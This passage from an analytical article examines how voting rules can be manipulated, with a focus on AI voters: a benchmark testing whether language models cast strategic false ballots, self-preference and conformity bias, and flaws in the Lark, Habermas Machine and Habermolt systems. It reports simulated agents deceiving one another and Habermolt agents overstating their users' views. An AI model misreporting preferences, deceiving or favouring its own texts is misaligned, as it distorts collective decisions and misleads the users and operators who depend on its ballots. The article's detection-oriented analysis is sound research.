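The researchers measured how much a voter gained compared with voting truthfully, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst options. A network could score below zero because a badly chosen untruthful ballot can make the outcome worse for the voter.

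The Borda count was comparatively easy to exploit. Networks given only the winner of each head-to-head contest gained by misreporting their preferences, and the size of each majority helped them further. In six-option elections, first-place counts helped them little or not at all. An operator who publishes interim results therefore helps manipulators less by publishing first-place counts than head-to-head results.

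Instant runoff was hard to manipulate with limited information, but a manipulator who knew every ballot could gain more under it than under some of the other rules. It therefore protects better against participants, who usually know little about each other's ballots, than against an operator who can read them all.

Overall, the hardest rules to exploit were maximin and Split Cycle, which both elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. When voters and options had random positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby options, even the best networks could not profit from lying under either rule. The eight rules tested did not include the Schulze method, which always chooses from Split Cycle's winners.

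Computational difficulty did not fully prevent manipulation. Deciding whether a voter can make a chosen option win under Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of options can grow, but networks still learned to benefit from lying under that rule in two of the three kinds of election. They fell further behind a fully informed manipulator as the number of options rose from three to six. Holliday and colleagues did not test more than six options because their method requires the network to choose among all possible rankings.

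### A benchmark for language models

Those networks learned to manipulate by training on many elections, whereas a language model would have to work out how to misreport its preferences from a written description. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published a benchmark for this ability in June 2026. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under the Borda count, instant runoff, plurality, approval voting and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories.

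The model plays one voter. The prompt gives its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. There are four versions of the prompt:

- Sincere: vote according to the true ranking.
- Strategic: get the best possible winner with any valid ballot.
- Civic: a reminder that honest voting matters, followed by a request to vote.
- Expert: act as a specialist in voting theory and find the best ballot.

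A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 rankings in a five-option election, and records which ones would improve the result. It can then tell apart lies that succeed, lies that fail when a better one was available, and lies told when no lie could help. A useful lie exists in exactly half of the elections by design, so the benchmark does not measure how often such opportunities arise.

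The paper gives only calibration baselines, not results for language models. Its main baseline is a voter that picks a valid ballot at random. When a useful lie exists, this voter picks one in 12.8% of Borda elections and 29.9% of instant-runoff elections. The rates probably differ partly because lower places often don't count under instant runoff, so many different rankings have the same effect. Borda was easier than instant runoff for Holliday and colleagues' networks to manipulate, so the random voter's lower rate under Borda doesn't show that the rule is harder to manipulate in practice.

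These baselines can also be used to judge a model's false ballots. About 93% of random ballots differ from the true ranking, so a false ballot chosen at random succeeds about 14% of the time under the Borda count and 32% under instant runoff. A model whose false ballots succeed no more often than this has shown no skill at manipulation, even if it casts false ballots frequently.

### Bias that looks like strategy

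A model can also cast a ballot that helps one option without trying to affect the result. In Habermolt, one of the systems described later, agents rank texts that include their own. If an agent wants its text to win, it has a reason to rank that text first and the strongest rival last. Merely finding its own phrasing clearer would also lead it to rank its text higher, but would give it no reason to single out the strongest rival for last place.

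Even an unintended preference of this kind can decide a Borda count if one model fills in every ballot. In the earlier example of three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, B wins by one point. If the model wrote A and ranks it one place too high wherever it can, the BCA ballots become BAC and A wins instead. Instant runoff elects A with or without this bias. An operator can check for self-preference by having several models rank the same texts and comparing where each text's author ranks it with where the other models do.

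Conformity can also change a ballot. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that makes a final decision after hearing from its peers. Its accuracy fell as the group opposing it grew, as its peers became more capable and as their arguments got longer. The experiment did not involve ranked ballots, but a simulated stakeholder that reads other ballots before voting could be swayed in the same way.

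Under plurality, conformity can look like a strategic compromise, in which a voter abandons a hopeless favourite for a more popular second choice. Under the Borda count, conformity is easier to tell from burying, in which a voter moves a popular rival down to help defeat it, because a conformist moves that rival up.

Models may also mislead others when their goals don't conflict. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived others in 28.65% of messages, while competing agents did so in 21.65%. A high rate of false ballots would therefore be weak evidence that a model was trying to elect a particular option.

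Better evidence would come from keeping the voter and the options the same while changing what a lie can achieve. Two of the earlier Borda examples could be used for this, both with a stakeholder whose true ranking is ABCD. If the stakeholder buries B by voting ACDB, A wins when the other ballots are BACD and BADC. The same lie backfires when the other ballots are BCAD and CBAD, because no ballot the stakeholder could cast would make A win. The table gives a typical response for each kind of voter.

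| Voter | Other ballots BACD and BADC | Other ballots BCAD and CBAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | ABCD | ABCD |
| Strategic | ACDB | ABCD |
| Biased against B | ACDB | ACDB |
| Conformist | BACD | BCAD |

A model's ballots vary between runs, so a tester would need many pairs of elections and many repetitions of each. The tester could also change the rule in the prompt so that one ballot drawn at random decides the result. Lying can't help a voter under that rule, so a strategic voter should return to its true ranking, but a biased one should still depart from it.

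These tests are harder to apply to a simulated shopkeeper because nobody has stated its true ranking. The operator can instead give the model the same description with and without information about the other ballots and the voting rule, then compare the ballots it writes. A model that knows neither the other ballots nor the rule has little basis for voting strategically, so a consistent tilt in its ballots is more likely to be bias.

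Asking for a private plan before the vote could also help. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues record an agent's private intention, public announcement and final action separately, so they can see whether the agent planned to break its word. A voting version could ask the stakeholder for its honest ranking, then its plan, then its ballot. Researchers would still need to check the plan against the ballots, because a model's explanation can be convincing without being the cause of its choice, as in the Zurich experiment by Yang and colleagues.

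## Lark, a system that selects plans by weighted Borda count

Lark, which Tanugula and colleagues published in October 2025, writes plans for decisions that affect several groups, such as where to build infrastructure. Its design borrows from biological evolution. Over several generations, the plans that simulated stakeholders rank highest survive and produce variants.

### One generation, step by step

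A language model first writes k plans for a scenario, which consists of a context, some objectives and a list of stakeholders. Each generation then goes through six steps:

1. The model revises some of the plans, chosen at random. It looks for a weakness, makes a small change and keeps the core of the plan. Tanugula and colleagues call this plasticity.
2. Each simulated stakeholder ranks all the plans.
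3. The system computes a weighted Borda score for each plan.
4. It reduces the scores of plans that exceed a target length.
5. It duplicates some plans, favouring those with high scores. The model then specialises each copy for one group of stakeholders or one objective, adding details that the original lacked.
6. The best k plans, from the old ones and the copies together, form the next generation.

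Stakeholder j has an influence weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. The Borda score of plan x is

B(x) = Σ w_j (k − rank_j(x)),

where rank_j(x) is the plan's place on stakeholder j's ballot. Scores therefore run from 0 to k − 1. If the plan is T(x) tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the target is T*, its fitness after the length penalty is

R(x) = B(x) · (1 − λ · max(0, (T(x) − T*) / T*)),

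where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how severe the penalty is. The probability that the system duplicates the plan is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(x) − R̄)/τ)),

where R̄ is the average fitness. A plan of average fitness has an even chance, and a smaller τ makes the outcome depend more sharply on fitness.

Suppose three stakeholders with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CBA. The target is 200 tokens, λ is 0.5 and τ is 0.1.

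| Plan | Borda score | Length in tokens | Fitness | Chance of duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 200 | 1.0 | 75% |
| B | 1.3 | 300 | 0.975 | 70% |
| C | 0.7 | 200 | 0.7 | 13% |

Plan B wins the Borda count, but plan A has the highest fitness because B is 100 tokens too long. Tanugula and colleagues define the "consensus strategy" as the plan with the highest Borda score, which is B, but the duplication formula uses fitness, which is higher for A. An operator has to decide which plan counts as the winner.

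The paper also does not explain how to score new copies. The system makes them after the stakeholders have voted, so a new copy has no Borda score when it competes for a place in the next generation. In the last generation, the system can return specialised copies that no stakeholder has ranked.

### The claim that the vote resists manipulation

Tanugula and colleagues describe their weighted Borda count as "robust to strategic manipulation", but they did not test this. In the same sentence, they correctly state that the rule does not need numerical utilities. The sentence's only citation is to Black's *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1986), a reprint of a 1958 book.

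That book is an odd source for a claim of robustness. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) cites page 182 of the 1958 edition for Borda's reputed remark that his scheme was only for honest men. The book may have been cited only for the point about utilities. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out complete protection against strategic voting unless one stakeholder's weight makes it a dictator.

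*An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tested two fast methods for dividing a coalition's points among rival options. Both were adapted from methods for packing bins and scheduling jobs on several processors. In many elections, an optimal manipulation was quick to find, and the study concludes that the Borda count offers little defence against coalitions.

A claim of robustness can be defensible if it specifies a measure and a condition. Durand's threshold for coalitions and Berker and colleagues' limit on the value of a single lie both specify these. If either kind of result had been available, Tanugula and colleagues could have cited it, but they would have had to check whether Lark's ballots met its conditions.

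Lehtinen defends the Borda count differently, arguing that strategic voting can improve the result. He simulated elections with 201 voters and three candidates, in which voters had only noisy information about one another. Some voters moved a second choice they disliked to last place, and others moved a second choice they liked to first place when their favourite seemed hopeless. The candidate with the highest total utility won more often than when everyone voted sincerely, because voters with strong feelings were more likely to misreport and so revealed how much they cared. Lehtinen found similar benefits under most common rules, so the advantage is not specific to the Borda count. The benefit also depends on some voters having stronger preferences than others. Lark's formulas assume that each stakeholder has a utility function, but the system receives only a ranking written by a model.

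Lark's simulated stakeholders may have no motive to lie, but this is a guess because the paper does not describe the ranking prompt. Having no such motive would be a property of the voters, so it would also hold if Lark used plurality voting. The operator could still change the result through the stakeholder descriptions, the weights or the length target.

### How much influence a weight gives

Tanugula and colleagues do not discuss the consequences of their formulas that this and the next three subsections describe. The examples are independent calculations, except where they draw on other named work.

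Lark's weights add up to 1, so a stakeholder can dictate the Borda count among k plans if its weight is above (k − 1)/k. The hardest case is when everyone else ranks its favourite last and its second choice first. If the stakeholder's weight is w, the favourite gains w points on the second choice from its own ballot and loses (1 − w)(k − 1) on the others. The threshold is 67% with three plans, 80% with five and about 97% with 32. Under plurality, instant runoff or the Schulze method, any weight over 50% is enough. In Lark, the length penalty can still push a long favourite out of the population.

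Smaller weights can also decide a vote. Suppose three stakeholders rank the plans ABC, CAB and CBA. With equal weights, C wins. With weights in the ratio 6:5:2, A wins with 1.31 points to C's 1.08, although stakeholders with 54% of the weight rank C first. An operator could therefore choose between A and C by adjusting only the weights.

The ratio comes from a shareholder example in *Weighted Committee Games* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2017). When the three stakeholders choose between two options by majority vote, these weights have the same effect as equal ones, because any two stakeholders outvote the third. The same is true under Copeland's rule, however many options there are. The Borda count is far more sensitive to the weights. Kurz and colleagues counted how many different decision procedures three voters can get by changing their weights, treating procedures as the same if they differ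 only in the names of the voters or options.

| Options | Borda count | Plurality | Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 505 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | at least 2,251 | 6 | 4 |

This sensitivity can be useful if the weights represent something real, such as group size, because a small change in a group's size can then affect the result. But it makes arbitrary weights harder to defend, and the paper gives no method for choosing weights.

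*Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much influence a weight gives a voter. The method replaces one voter's ranking with a different one at random, records how often the winner changes, and scales the result so that a voter with no influence scores 0 and a dictator scores 1. The index assumes that all combinations of rankings are equally likely, which is not true of simulated ballots. A Lark operator could instead start from the system's own ballots, replace each stakeholder's ranking in turn, and publish the results beside the weights.

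### Copies that change the vote

Lark's duplication step creates near-copies of plans, which can distort a Borda count. If three of five equally weighted stakeholders rank the plans A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C, then A scores 1.6, B 1.4 and C 0. Suppose Lark then duplicates B but not A, and the copy, B2, replaces C. If every stakeholder ranks B2 just below B, three ballots become A, B, B2 and two become B, B2, A. B still scores 1.4, but A drops to 1.2 and loses, although every stakeholder still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

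In this example, B's score stays the same because every stakeholder already ranked B above C. If some had ranked C above B, replacing C with the copy would have raised B's score as well.

How often the system duplicates B but not A depends on τ. With τ = 1 and a separate draw for each plan, this would happen about 21% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the system would nearly always duplicate both. Duplication can widen a narrow lead as well as overturn it. If a copy of A takes C's place and stakeholders rank it just below A, A's lead over B grows from 0.2 points to 0.8.

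Specialisation may prevent both effects. The model has to adapt each copy to a particular group or objective, so a version of a transport plan written for commuters may rise on the commuters' ballots and fall on the shopkeepers', which makes it a real alternative to the original. But if the model changes only a few details, stakeholders may well rank the copy next to the original. An operator who records which plan each copy came from can check the ballots for this.

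### When the length penalty reverses the vote

The length penalty multiplies a plan's Borda score by a factor that falls as the plan gets longer. The factor reaches zero when the plan is (1 + 1/λ) times its target length, and is negative beyond that. With λ = 1 and a target of 200 tokens, the factor is zero at 400 tokens and −0.5 at 500. A 500-token plan therefore has a fitness of −1.5 if its Borda score is 3 and −2 if its score is 4, so more support makes a plan this long less likely to survive.

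If five plans are all 500 tokens long and every stakeholder ranks them in the same order, the fitness order is the exact reverse.

| Place on every ballot | Borda score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −2 |
| Second | 3 | −1.5 |
| Third | 2 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | −0.5 |
| Last | 0 | 0 |

The plan that everyone likes least is then the most likely to be duplicated. A smaller λ raises the token count at which this happens, to 600 if λ is 0.5, but only a λ of zero prevents it.

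Setting negative factors to zero would stop the reversal, but it would leave all very long plans tied. Subtracting a penalty from the Borda score, instead of multiplying, would avoid both problems. As long as every plan is short enough to have a positive factor, the published formula is monotonic within a single count, because moving a plan up a ranking raises its fitness and cannot raise any other plan's. Across generations, Lark also drops plans and scores the rest again, and this repeated elimination is a separate reason that extra support can harm a plan.

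Even a positive factor can override a unanimous vote. If every stakeholder ranks A first and B second among five plans, A scores 4 and B scores 3. With λ = 1, A's fitness falls to 2 if it is 300 tokens long, while B's stays at 3 if it is 200 tokens long. An operator may want this trade-off, but should tell stakeholders that a shorter plan can beat one they all prefer.

### Two measures that are easy to misread

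Lark measures agreement among its stakeholders by dividing the standard deviation of the plans' Borda scores by their mean. A high value indicates strong consensus, but Tanugula and colleagues interpret a low value that way. If all stakeholders rank three plans ABC, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the measure is 0.82, the highest value possible with three plans. If two equally weighted stakeholders rank them ABC and CBA, every plan scores 1 and the measure is 0.

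The error does not affect which plan wins, because the measure is not used to select plans, but it could lead an operator to present a deeply divided panel as united. With equal weights, dividing the measure by its maximum and squaring the result gives Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard statistic that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. With unequal weights, the measure can reflect one stakeholder's dominance rather than agreement. For example, if the stakeholders with opposite rankings have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Lark's measure is 0.65.

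Lark also tracks efficiency, defined as the average of each plan's Borda score divided by its length. Borda scores compare plans only with one another, and because the weights add up to 1, the average score of k plans is always (k − 1)/2. With five plans, the average is 2 regardless of their quality. If all five shrink from 400 tokens to 200, efficiency doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, even if the plans get worse.

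### What the evaluation measured

Tanugula and colleagues tested Lark on 30 synthetic scenarios, five in each of six areas: trade-offs between stakeholders, policy proposals, product roadmaps, campaign plans, infrastructure siting and clinical decisions. They compared 14 systems: the full version of Lark, four versions with one mechanism removed or replaced, and nine language models working alone. Lark ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, for five generations.

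Two judges, both running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers out of 50 for completeness, feasibility, detail, respect for constraints and clarity. The researchers hid the systems' names and shuffled the order of the answers. The table shows eight of the 14 systems.

| System | Mean score out of 50 | Mean rank out of 14 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lark, full version | 29.4 | 2.55 | $0.016 |
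| OpenAI o3 | 28.8 | 4.30 | $0.016 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27.9 | 4.40 | $0.006 |
| Lark without the length penalty | 27.2 | 6.15 | $0.011 |
| Lark with simple averaging | 27.0 | 6.55 | $0.006 |
| Lark without plasticity | 26.2 | 8.30 | $0.010 |
| Lark without duplication | 25.9 | 8.95 | $0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 23.7 | 10.60 | $0.002 |

Lark's process clearly improved on the model it was built from. Its leads over o3 and Qwen3 were not statistically significant, and newer models have overtaken both of these 2025 models. The length penalty seems to have done no serious harm in these scenarios, since the version without it scored lower. But that version also cost less to run, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to save computation.

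The 2.4-point gap between the Borda count and simple averaging was statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. The paper does not specify what the simpler version averaged. Averaging the stakeholders' ranks with equal weights would put the plans in the same order as an unweighted Borda count, so the two versions must have differed in something else, such as the weights or the use of ratings instead of rankings. The Borda version also cost more than twice as much per task, which suggests a larger difference, because adding up Borda points takes almost no computation. The experiment did not include instant runoff, the Schulze method or any other voting rule.

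These scores don't measure resistance to manipulation, because no stakeholder in the experiment had an incentive to misreport and no one tested whether a false ballot would change the winner. The judges assessed the finished texts, and a plan can be well written even if a rigged vote selected it. The scores also don't show that real stakeholders would accept the plans, because the scenarios were invented, the stakeholders were simulated, and the judges were copies of one model, which may share the same errors.

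Tanugula and colleagues call their results preliminary and a proof of concept. Their open questions include whether Lark works on real problems, how it performs with other models and settings, how stable the ranked vote is with more stakeholders, and how much time and energy the system uses. They left out Anthropic's Claude and some other commercial models for lack of funds. They plan trials in policy, healthcare and organisations, and tests with 10 to 50 stakeholders, but they list no plans to test strategic voting.

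## The Habermas Machine and Habermolt, where predicted rankings choose a statement

Lark uses the Borda count to choose between plans. The Habermas Machine and Habermolt use the Schulze method to choose between statements, and both start from the views of real people. In the Habermas Machine study, participants ranked the final statements themselves. Habermolt's users are usually absent, so AI agents write and rank the statements for them.

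### A simulated election followed by a real one

Google DeepMind named the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes how it works. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then ran a simulated election:

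1. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted how much each participant would agree with each statement, which gave one ranking per participant.
3. The Schulze method picked a winner from these predicted rankings.

According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer based on the paper and its supplementary materials, the system repeated this process to produce four finalists. The participants ranked the finalists, and the Schulze method picked a winner from their real ballots. They then critiqued the winner, the system used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

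The reward model scores one statement at a time, using the question and one person's opinion, which rules out circular judgments and menu effects.

### What the study found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this does not show how the system compares with an expert.

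In the three main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Groups also became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. Division did not fall in this way in a separate cohort that only read one another's opinions. The researchers found similar effects in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

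Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed, such as the simulated election or the extra training of the writing model. They report that the simulated election contributed most to participants' endorsement of the statements. This supports predicting people's rankings and using them to choose a statement. It does not show that the Schulze method was better than other voting rules, because every election in the study used it.

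Selection may also help less when the predictions are worse. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the Habermas Machine built on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, and found no clear improvement from adding candidates. Its main measure was a language model's estimate of how badly a statement fits the participant it suits least, so lower scores are better. The average was 15.54 with one candidate, which involves no selection, and 15.55 with 50. These scores did not come from people, so they do not contradict the original finding about endorsement.

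### What participants can and cannot correct

The reward model narrows up to 64 statements to four before anyone votes. Participants can rank an overrated finalist last, but they never see a statement that the model wrongly rejected.

Suppose three of five participants would prefer a statement that proposes a trial of a lower voting age in local elections. The model wrongly predicts how one of the three would rank the statements, and so predicts a majority against every statement that proposes the trial. None of these statements reaches the final, and the participants can only choose among four that leave the trial out.

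Running four simulated elections offers little protection against such a mistake, because all four use the same model and the same opinions. If each election had an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the trial, all four would do so less than 1% of the time, but if a single misreading caused all the errors, the chance would stay at 30%.

Participants can use critiques to recover a missing idea, for example by writing that the winning statement should mention a trial. In a further experiment, participants ranked revised statements more favourably when the system had received their critiques. Critiques also seem to help minorities. Minority opinions had an estimated weight of 0.29 in the original statements, which matched the average size of the minority, and 0.36 in the revised ones, based on an analysis of the texts' embeddings. However, the revised statements must pass through the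 same reward model before participants see them.

Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may misread some people, such as those who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, more often than others. They suggest asking a participant for more information when the model is unsure, or counting several plausible rankings instead of a single best guess. An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores directly, which may have left more room for exaggeration.

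An operator could look for wrongly rejected statements by adding a randomly chosen rejected statement to each final. Comparing predictions with real votes on the finalists alone would miss these errors, because the model predicted that people would like every finalist.

### The case for Schulze over Borda

The 2024 paper justifies its choice of the Schulze method by independence of clones, which keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote. The explainer also cites the method's robustness to strategic voting.

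Near-copies are likely when one model writes 16 statements from the same opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the system blocked only exact repeats. Two rewordings of a statement may not be exact clones, because the reward model could score another statement between them. Even so, the Schulze method is safer than the Borda count when many drafts are nearly the same.

The Schulze method also suits a vote held in batches. Suppose one of the 64 statements would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If the model predicts the rankings correctly, that statement wins its batch of 16 and then the final. Under the Borda count, it may lose in its batch. If three ballots ranked the leading statements in a batch ABC and two ranked them BCA, the Borda count would send B to the final, and participants would never see A.

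Dividing the people into batches is riskier. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and then among the clusters. If each stage were a simple majority vote, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people, or 22% of the residents. The system looks for common ground instead of just counting majorities, but an operator should still check the final statement with all 1,000 residents.

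The evidence on strategic voting also favours the Schulze method, although it comes from much larger electorates. In Durand's model with 16 options, the Schulze method is safe from coalitions if 14% of voters share the same ranking, while the Borda count requires 82%. In a group of five, a single participant can matter far more than these thresholds suggest, and the Schulze method can still be manipulated.

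Small groups also make ties more likely. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that the Schulze method has a unique winner when all margins of victory differ, but otherwise may need a more complex tie-breaking procedure. Five complete ballots can produce margins of only one, three or five votes, and 16 statements form 120 pairs, so many margins must be equal. Equal margins do not matter if there is a Condorcet winner, but without one the tie-break may decide the result.

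The strongest argument for the Borda count here is that a majority's favourite may be a poor statement of common ground. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) recommends a standard called the proportional veto core. Under this standard, any group of participants can block a share of the statements slightly smaller than the group's share of all participants. For example, with five participants and three statements, two people who agree can block one statement.

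If three participants rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the two can block A, which they rank last. All five can block C, because everyone prefers B to C. This leaves only B. The Borda count elects B, but the Schulze method elects A.

The Borda count can also choose a vetoed statement. If two ballots rank the statements ABC, one ACB, one BCA and one CBA, A wins with 6 points to 5 for B and 4 for C, although two of the five participants rank it last. An operator who wants to guarantee this protection to minorities therefore needs a different rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* suggests vote by veto, which always chooses from the core, or limiting any other rule to statements in the core. It also questions whether 16 candidates and four finalists are enough, since no voting rule can choose a compromise that the model did not write.

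### Habermolt and its absent users

In the Habermas Machine study, people spent about an hour writing opinions and critiques and ranking statements. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this work for their users. An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file, called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views.

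The agent then writes an opinion for the user, reads everyone else's and may propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Deliberations have no fixed rounds, so the result can change whenever an agent joins, someone proposes a statement or a user makes a correction. By May 2026, the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

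The ranking prompt tells the agent to consider its user's values, but also to "Rank vague statements LOW". The agent may therefore rank a general statement of principle near the bottom even if its user would be happy with it. This instruction comes from the operator and affects the ballots of all agents hosted on the site.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they had not first interviewed the user about the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747.

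These figures suggest that a model fills gaps in its information about the user with its own default views. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the interviewed users may have had more varied views to begin with. A longer memory did not make opinions more distinctive, so asking users about the issue may matter more than collecting general information about them.

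Users can edit an opinion, a ranking or a statement at any time, but of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised an opinion. Some of the corrections softened claims that the agent had made too strongly, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. An agent can therefore exaggerate its user's views even if the user wrote nothing misleading. Correcting the agent's memory affects its future contributions but leaves similar mistakes in older deliberations.

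The low revision rate does not mean that the other 83 users approved of what their agents wrote. Low and Duys, the platform's founders, suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026) that people rarely check their agents' work when the outcome will not change anything. They also acknowledge that someone could influence the result by sending in several agents or giving one a more extreme position. The Schulze method cannot prevent people from sending in several agents, because it counts every agent's ballot equally. An extra agent could also make the result worse for the person who sent it, since the method violates the participation criterion.

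### Ten ways to choose a statement

Low and colleagues compared ten methods of producing a statement from the agents' opinions in ten deliberations. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the statements for representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, they used each agent's profile and opinion to judge whether the statement fitted that agent better than a baseline statement written by a model in a single call. For actionability, they scored each statement from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows five of the ten methods.

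| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge) | Representativeness (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt with the Schulze method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Bradley–Terry on the same rankings | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Single call, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single call, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Model-written options, ranked by agents, Bradley–Terry | 24% | 36% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

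The first two rows in effect compare the Schulze method with the Borda count. When every agent ranks every statement, a Bradley–Terry model puts the statements in Borda order, as explained earlier for reward models. The Schulze method's statements were five percentage points more representative according to both judges, while the Bradley–Terry statements were slightly more actionable. With only ten deliberations, these small differences could be due to chance. Low and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two methods does not drive the trade-off between representativeness and actionability.

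The prompt made a bigger difference, as telling a model to be specific roughly doubled its actionability score. The judges disagreed about whether this made the statement less representative. Claude preferred the more specific statement to the baseline for 87% of agents, while GPT did so for only 26%. No users took part in the evaluation. Both judges read what the agents had written about their users, so a statement could score well by matching opinions that the agents had got wrong.

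Low and colleagues had expected trouble from letting the same agents write and rank statements, since an agent may write to win instead of expressing its user's view. But Habermolt did better on representativeness than the methods that separated the two tasks. This result does not rule out self-preference, because Habermolt's statements had accumulated over weeks, while those from the other methods came from a single round.

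### How a new statement enters old ballots

When someone proposes a new statement, Habermolt inserts it at the median rank of each existing ballot and recalculates the winner. Low and colleagues call this starting position "unbiased", and agents can change it the next time they run. The examples below are independent calculations showing that the starting position can decide the vote.

Suppose the old ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB, and someone proposes a new statement, N. The median rank is second place, which another statement already occupies on each ballot. If N goes just above that statement, the ballots become ANBC, BNCA and CNAB. N then beats each of A, B and C by 2 to 1, so it wins before any agent has read it. If N goes just below, the ballots become ABNC, BCNA and CANB, and N loses to each of the others by 2 to 1.

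The paper specifies only the median rank for a new statement. When the number of old statements is odd, the platform's code has to place the new one just above or just below the middle statement, and the paper does not state which.

The problem can arise without a majority cycle. On the ballots ABC, CBA and BAC, B is a compromise that beats both A and C. Placing N just above the middle statement on each ballot makes N beat B too, because B is the middle statement on two of the three ballots.

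| Old ballots | Rule | Winner before | N just above the middle | N just below the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | Schulze or Borda | Three-way tie | N | Three-way tie |
| ABC, CBA, BAC | Schulze or Borda | B | N | B |
| Three ABC, two BCA | Schulze | A | A | A |
| Three ABC, two BCA | Borda | B | N | B |

The last two rows show an advantage of the Schulze method. A is first on three of the five ballots, so it still beats N by 3 to 2. Under the Borda count, N wins with 10 points to 9 each for A and B, because second place on every ballot earns more points than A's and B's mixtures of high and low places.

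Placing N just above the middle helps it less as the list grows. N starts out winning 67% of its head-to-head comparisons with three old statements, and 53% with 15. With an even number of old statements, N can go exactly in the middle, where it wins half of its comparisons and so cannot beat every rival.

Inserting statements this way can also defeat the protection against clones. In the second row of the table, N could be a rewording of C, which is last on two of the three ballots. If the agents had read N, they would probably have ranked it next to C, and B would still win. But if the platform places N just above the middle on every ballot, N wins. An agent could make a losing statement win by resubmitting it in different words, without changing anyone's ballot.

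This advantage lasts until enough agents rank the new statement for themselves. Low and colleagues do not report how long that usually takes or how often an agent moves a statement from its starting position. Users are unlikely to notice the problem because few of them revise anything.

Low and colleagues say that the Schulze method needs a complete ranking from every agent, but the method treats unranked options as tied for last, which would disadvantage a new statement until agents had read it. It would be fairer to leave each new statement out of the count until most agents have ranked it. The platform could also compare it with each other statement using only the ballots of agents that have ranked both, and show users how many ballots each comparison used.
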